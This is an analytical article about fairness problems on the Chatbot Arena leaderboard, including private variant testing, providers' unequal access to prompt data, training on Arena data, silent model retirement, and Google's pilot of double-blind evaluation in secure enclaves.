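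They promised instead to label a released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. That threshold was too generous. A provider testing exactly ten variants would have avoided the label, so Google would have avoided it even if it had tested all ten of its codenamed models at once. The label would also have come off too early. For the best of ten identical variants with 2,000 test votes each, 2,000 new votes would reduce the expected error only from 12 points to 6.

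The "preliminary" label that the Arena has used since September 2025 is stricter because it applies no matter how many variants the provider entered. It marks a score as new but doesn't show how many other variants the provider tried.

Hays and colleagues propose a different fix that requires neither full publication nor a limit. Each provider would rank its own models in advance, and no model could score higher than one its provider had ranked above it. A provider that submitted two identical copies would have to rank one first before knowing which would score higher by chance. If the lower-ranked copy scored higher, the Arena would reduce its score to match the other's, so submitting the second copy would not improve the provider's chance of a high score.

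## Did Google get more data from the Arena, and does such data help?

Google's models answered about a fifth of all Arena prompts, roughly as many as OpenAI's and far more than most providers' models. Training on Arena data can make a small model much better at Arena-style questions, though the experiment that found this used an AI judge instead of human voters. Google has disclosed that it trained Gemma on prompts from a public Arena dataset, but this does not show whether it trained Gemini on the prompts it received during battles.

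### How prompts reach a provider

A provider that runs its model on its own servers receives the user's prompt in each of that model's battles and can keep it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), about half of whom work at Google, warn in *Double Blind Evals* that testing a model this way shows its owner the prompts in plain text. The provider doesn't learn from the request which answer the user preferred or what the other model wrote.

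Some providers, especially those with downloadable models, leave the hosting to another company and don't receive the prompts directly. They can use the Arena's public datasets or request 20% of the data on their own models, which includes votes as well as prompts.

A provider can collect more prompts if it enters more variants, or if the Arena shows its models more often or keeps them in battles for longer. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, according to Singh and colleagues.

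### Google's share

The researchers estimated each provider's share from the battle counts that the Arena publishes. Three million votes meant six million answers, because every battle has two, and they credited each answer to the provider of the model. Google's share was 19.2%, or about 1.15 million prompts, and OpenAI's was 20.4%. The split by type of licence was:

| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
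|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model. The gap between Google and a small laboratory is much larger, which means much of Google's advantage comes from entering more models. "The Leaderboard Illusion" recorded 15 public Google models in early 2025, compared with nine from OpenAI, the next highest.

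The 19.2% is an estimate of the share of answers that came from Google's models, and Google's servers may have received a larger or smaller share of the prompts. The estimate appears to include Gemma, which other companies can host, so it could overstate what Google received. It also leaves out private tests, which probably has the opposite effect.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper's figures for open models, putting the share of such models at 40.9% and saying the paper had put it at 8.8%. The lower figure covers only models with fully open licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. "The Leaderboard Illusion" classes Llama and Gemma as open-weight because their licences are more restrictive. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

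The figures may match partly by coincidence, because the two sides also seem to use different units. A second-anniversary post by LMArena (2025) describes the 41% as the share of battles that involve an open model, and another LMArena post uses similar wording. If open models gave 38.6% of answers and the pairings were random, about 62% of battles would involve at least one open model. If only 41% of battles did, open models would have given about 23% of answers. Taken literally, LMArena's figure therefore implies a smaller share of answers for open models than its critics' estimate does. Either way, proprietary models received most of the data.

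### The 34% peak

The Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues report peak sampling rates of 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, and about 3% for Reka and the Allen Institute for AI. Each figure is the highest single-day rate for any of the provider's models, measured in battles the researchers' program ran in early 2025.

Google's peak daily rate comes from 31 January, when enigma, one of its ten codenames, appeared in 52 of 152 battles. With a sample of that size, the 95% range for the true rate is about 27% to 42%. The true rate was probably in the lower part of that range, because the highest of many daily rates is likely to have been pushed up by chance, much as best-of-N selection favours lucky scores. Comparing peaks also exaggerates the gap between large and small providers, because providers with more models have more chances at a high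 figure.

Luck does not explain the whole peak. Enigma appeared in 52 battles that day. If its true rate had been 10%, it would typically have appeared in about 15, and 52 would have been almost impossible. Another Google model, codenamed goblin, appeared 36 times, and two public Google models appeared a combined 18 times. Google's models gave at least 106 of the day's 304 answers, or 35%, nearly twice Google's estimated long-run share.

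Google's four highest rates were all for unreleased models: enigma, followed by phantom at 25%, goblin at 24% and gemini-test at 21%. None of Google's public models exceeded 11%, while DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, which anyone can download, each reached about 13%. OpenAI's highest rate, 34%, was also for a public model, GPT-4.5.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users want to try them, and new models more often so that their scores settle quickly. Newness explains Google's peaks better than quality does, since every private variant is new. Showing new models more often is a reasonable way to measure them, but it gives extra prompts to a provider that keeps submitting variants and leaves fewer battles for public models.

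### Does training on Arena data help?

To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

The researchers then gave each copy the 500 prompts in ArenaHard. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. The researchers also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The third column below shows the share of comparisons each copy won, converted into points on the Arena's scale.

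| Arena data in training | ArenaHard comparisons won | Equivalent gap to Llama | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Measured in percentage points, three quarters of that gain came from the first 30% of Arena data.

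The operators object that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. They are right that the size of the gain may differ, because the judge, GPT-4o, may reward a particular style more than people do, and better answers to 500 prompts may not carry over fully to new ones. But the Arena published ArenaHard as a substitute test, and its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. It would be surprising if such a large gain on ArenaHard came with no gain on the Arena.

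The result is harder to apply to Google. The copy trained without Arena data lost three quarters of its comparisons, so any large collection of realistic chats might have helped it. The researchers did not compare Arena data with chats from elsewhere. Google may already have similar conversations from its own chatbot, in which case Arena prompts would add less. The benefit could also be larger than the experiment showed, because the researchers did not try to find the best mixture of training data and believe some large providers could train on five to ten times as much Arena data.

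"The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, which means learning the quirks of one test instead of a general skill. This is possible, but a short round of training on conversations rarely teaches a model many new facts, so MMLU might have stayed flat even if the model had become much more useful to talk to. A blind comparison by people outside the Arena would have been a better check.

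### Repeated prompts

Old prompts are more useful if users keep asking the same questions. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations with Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month reduced the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again in January with the same wording, or 9% if near-duplicates are included.

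A provider could prepare answers to these questions, but most prompts did not reappear the next month. The Arena also limits how much the most common prompts affect scores. Since strengthening its filter in July 2025, it has kept only some of the votes on those prompts. The Arena says this removes around 10% of all votes.

Recent prompts are probably more useful as a guide to what users want. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A provider that noticed the change early could improve its model's Russian before the next release. It could also write new training examples that resemble Arena prompts without using the originals.

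### What has Google disclosed?

According to its technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained its Gemma 2 models on the prompts, but not the answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Arena's founders collected this public dataset of one million conversations from the Arena and a related demonstration site.

Anyone could download that dataset, so Google did not need special access. But Google's use of it does show that its researchers considered such prompts worth training on, even without the answers. A provider that hosts its own model receives similar prompts from every battle.

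However, Gemma and Gemini are separate families, and the Gemma 2 disclosure does not establish how Google trained Gemini. Singh and colleagues think providers probably use their Arena data because a high rank is so valuable. That is a reasonable guess about the industry, but they have no direct evidence that Google did so with Gemini.

If Google did get more data from the Arena, it probably used the data as the Arena's operators intended. Under its April 2026 policy, the Arena shares conversation data from private tests with providers to help them improve their models. The fairness complaint is therefore mainly about how much data each provider can get.

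### Retired models

A model stops receiving prompts when the Arena retires it, either by removing it from battles or by cutting its sampling rate to almost zero. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but the Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes all 205 models as silently retired, but its breakdown by licence suggests that some of them were on the official list of retired models. Probably closer to 160 were retired without being listed, which is still most of the models on the leaderboard.

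The Arena retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. The difference is modest, and some of it may reflect the models' age or quality. It had a larger effect on the mix of models that remained. About 24 of the 38 models still active (63%) were proprietary, compared with about half of the original 243.

Under the loose rules at the time, the Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Outsiders could not tell which condition the operators had applied, or what prices they had used for models that were free to download.

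Retiring models can also distort scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins into scores, assumes the relative strengths of two models stay the same. If users start asking different questions, a retired model keeps a score based on the old ones.

The researchers illustrated this by simulating four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one task but only 20% on the other. Early battles were mostly on the task that suited B, and later ones mostly on the task that suited D. When D was removed halfway through, it missed the battles it was likely to win. D and one other model then ranked too low, and the remaining two ranked too high.

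Such large reversals are unlikely between most real models, so the simulation shows how the distortion arises but not how big it is on the Arena. Heavy retirement could also leave groups of models with no opponents in common, which would make reliable comparison between the groups impossible. The researchers demonstrate this with seven simulated models but do not show that it has happened on the Arena. It is unlikely among the leaders, which appear often and meet many of the same opponents. Retirement is therefore a bigger problem for scoring older models than for deciding which model ranks first.

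### What the Arena has changed

For sampling, Singh and colleagues recommend a rule that the Arena's own researchers had proposed. It favours the pairs of models for which another vote would reduce uncertainty the most. If a pair has n votes and the standard deviation of its results is σ, then

chance of choosing the pair ∝ σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes would come up about 31 times as often as an equally variable pair with 1,000. Under-sampled open models would get more battles, but so would new private variants, which start with no votes. The rule would reduce Google's data advantage only if the Arena also limited the number of variants.

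The Arena had not fully adopted this rule by April 2026. Under its policy, sampling of public models is "typically uniform", but new and leading models are sampled more often. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and give up to 40% of all answers, so a provider with many variants could still collect a lot of data.

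The Arena has done more to correct the scores than to change who gets the data. In July 2025 it introduced an improved weighting method that gives less influence to battles that appear more often. The Arena says this produces wider error ranges and more ties. Weighting can prevent frequent sampling from skewing a score, but it doesn't affect who gets the data, because the provider receives the prompt however the vote is weighted.

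The researchers propose retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each licence group once scores have settled. They also want the Arena to publish a full list of retired models. The operators accepted the list, which starts on 15 June 2025 according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, but did not adopt the 30% rule. The Arena can still retire a model if a newer version exists or if several providers offer better and cheaper ones.

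In the same policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, which would have let outsiders calculate sampling rates. In the April 2026 version, LMArena promises to share only a fraction of the platform's data.

### Testing Gemini with hidden prompts

Google has tried a way to have a model tested without Google seeing the prompts, though not on the Arena. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The paper compares a developer who sees the test prompts to a student who sees the exam questions in advance.

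The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where the chip encrypts everything in memory. Google and the evaluators first checked a signed fingerprint of the software to confirm what it would do with their data. Google then sent the model, and the evaluators sent their prompts. The enclave ran the test, returned summary results to the evaluators and shut down.

AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used unreleased safety prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to test for harmful content in a local context. Neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that developed the pilot's software.

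Trask and colleagues explain that a cloud company could still break the protection by colluding with the maker of the chips. Google was the cloud company in this pilot, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to collude with it.

An enclave could stop providers from collecting Arena prompts, but it would be hard to introduce. The Arena runs live conversations with many companies' models, and each company would have to put its models in enclaves and give up data it can now use to improve them. Hiding the prompts would also not prevent best-of-N selection.
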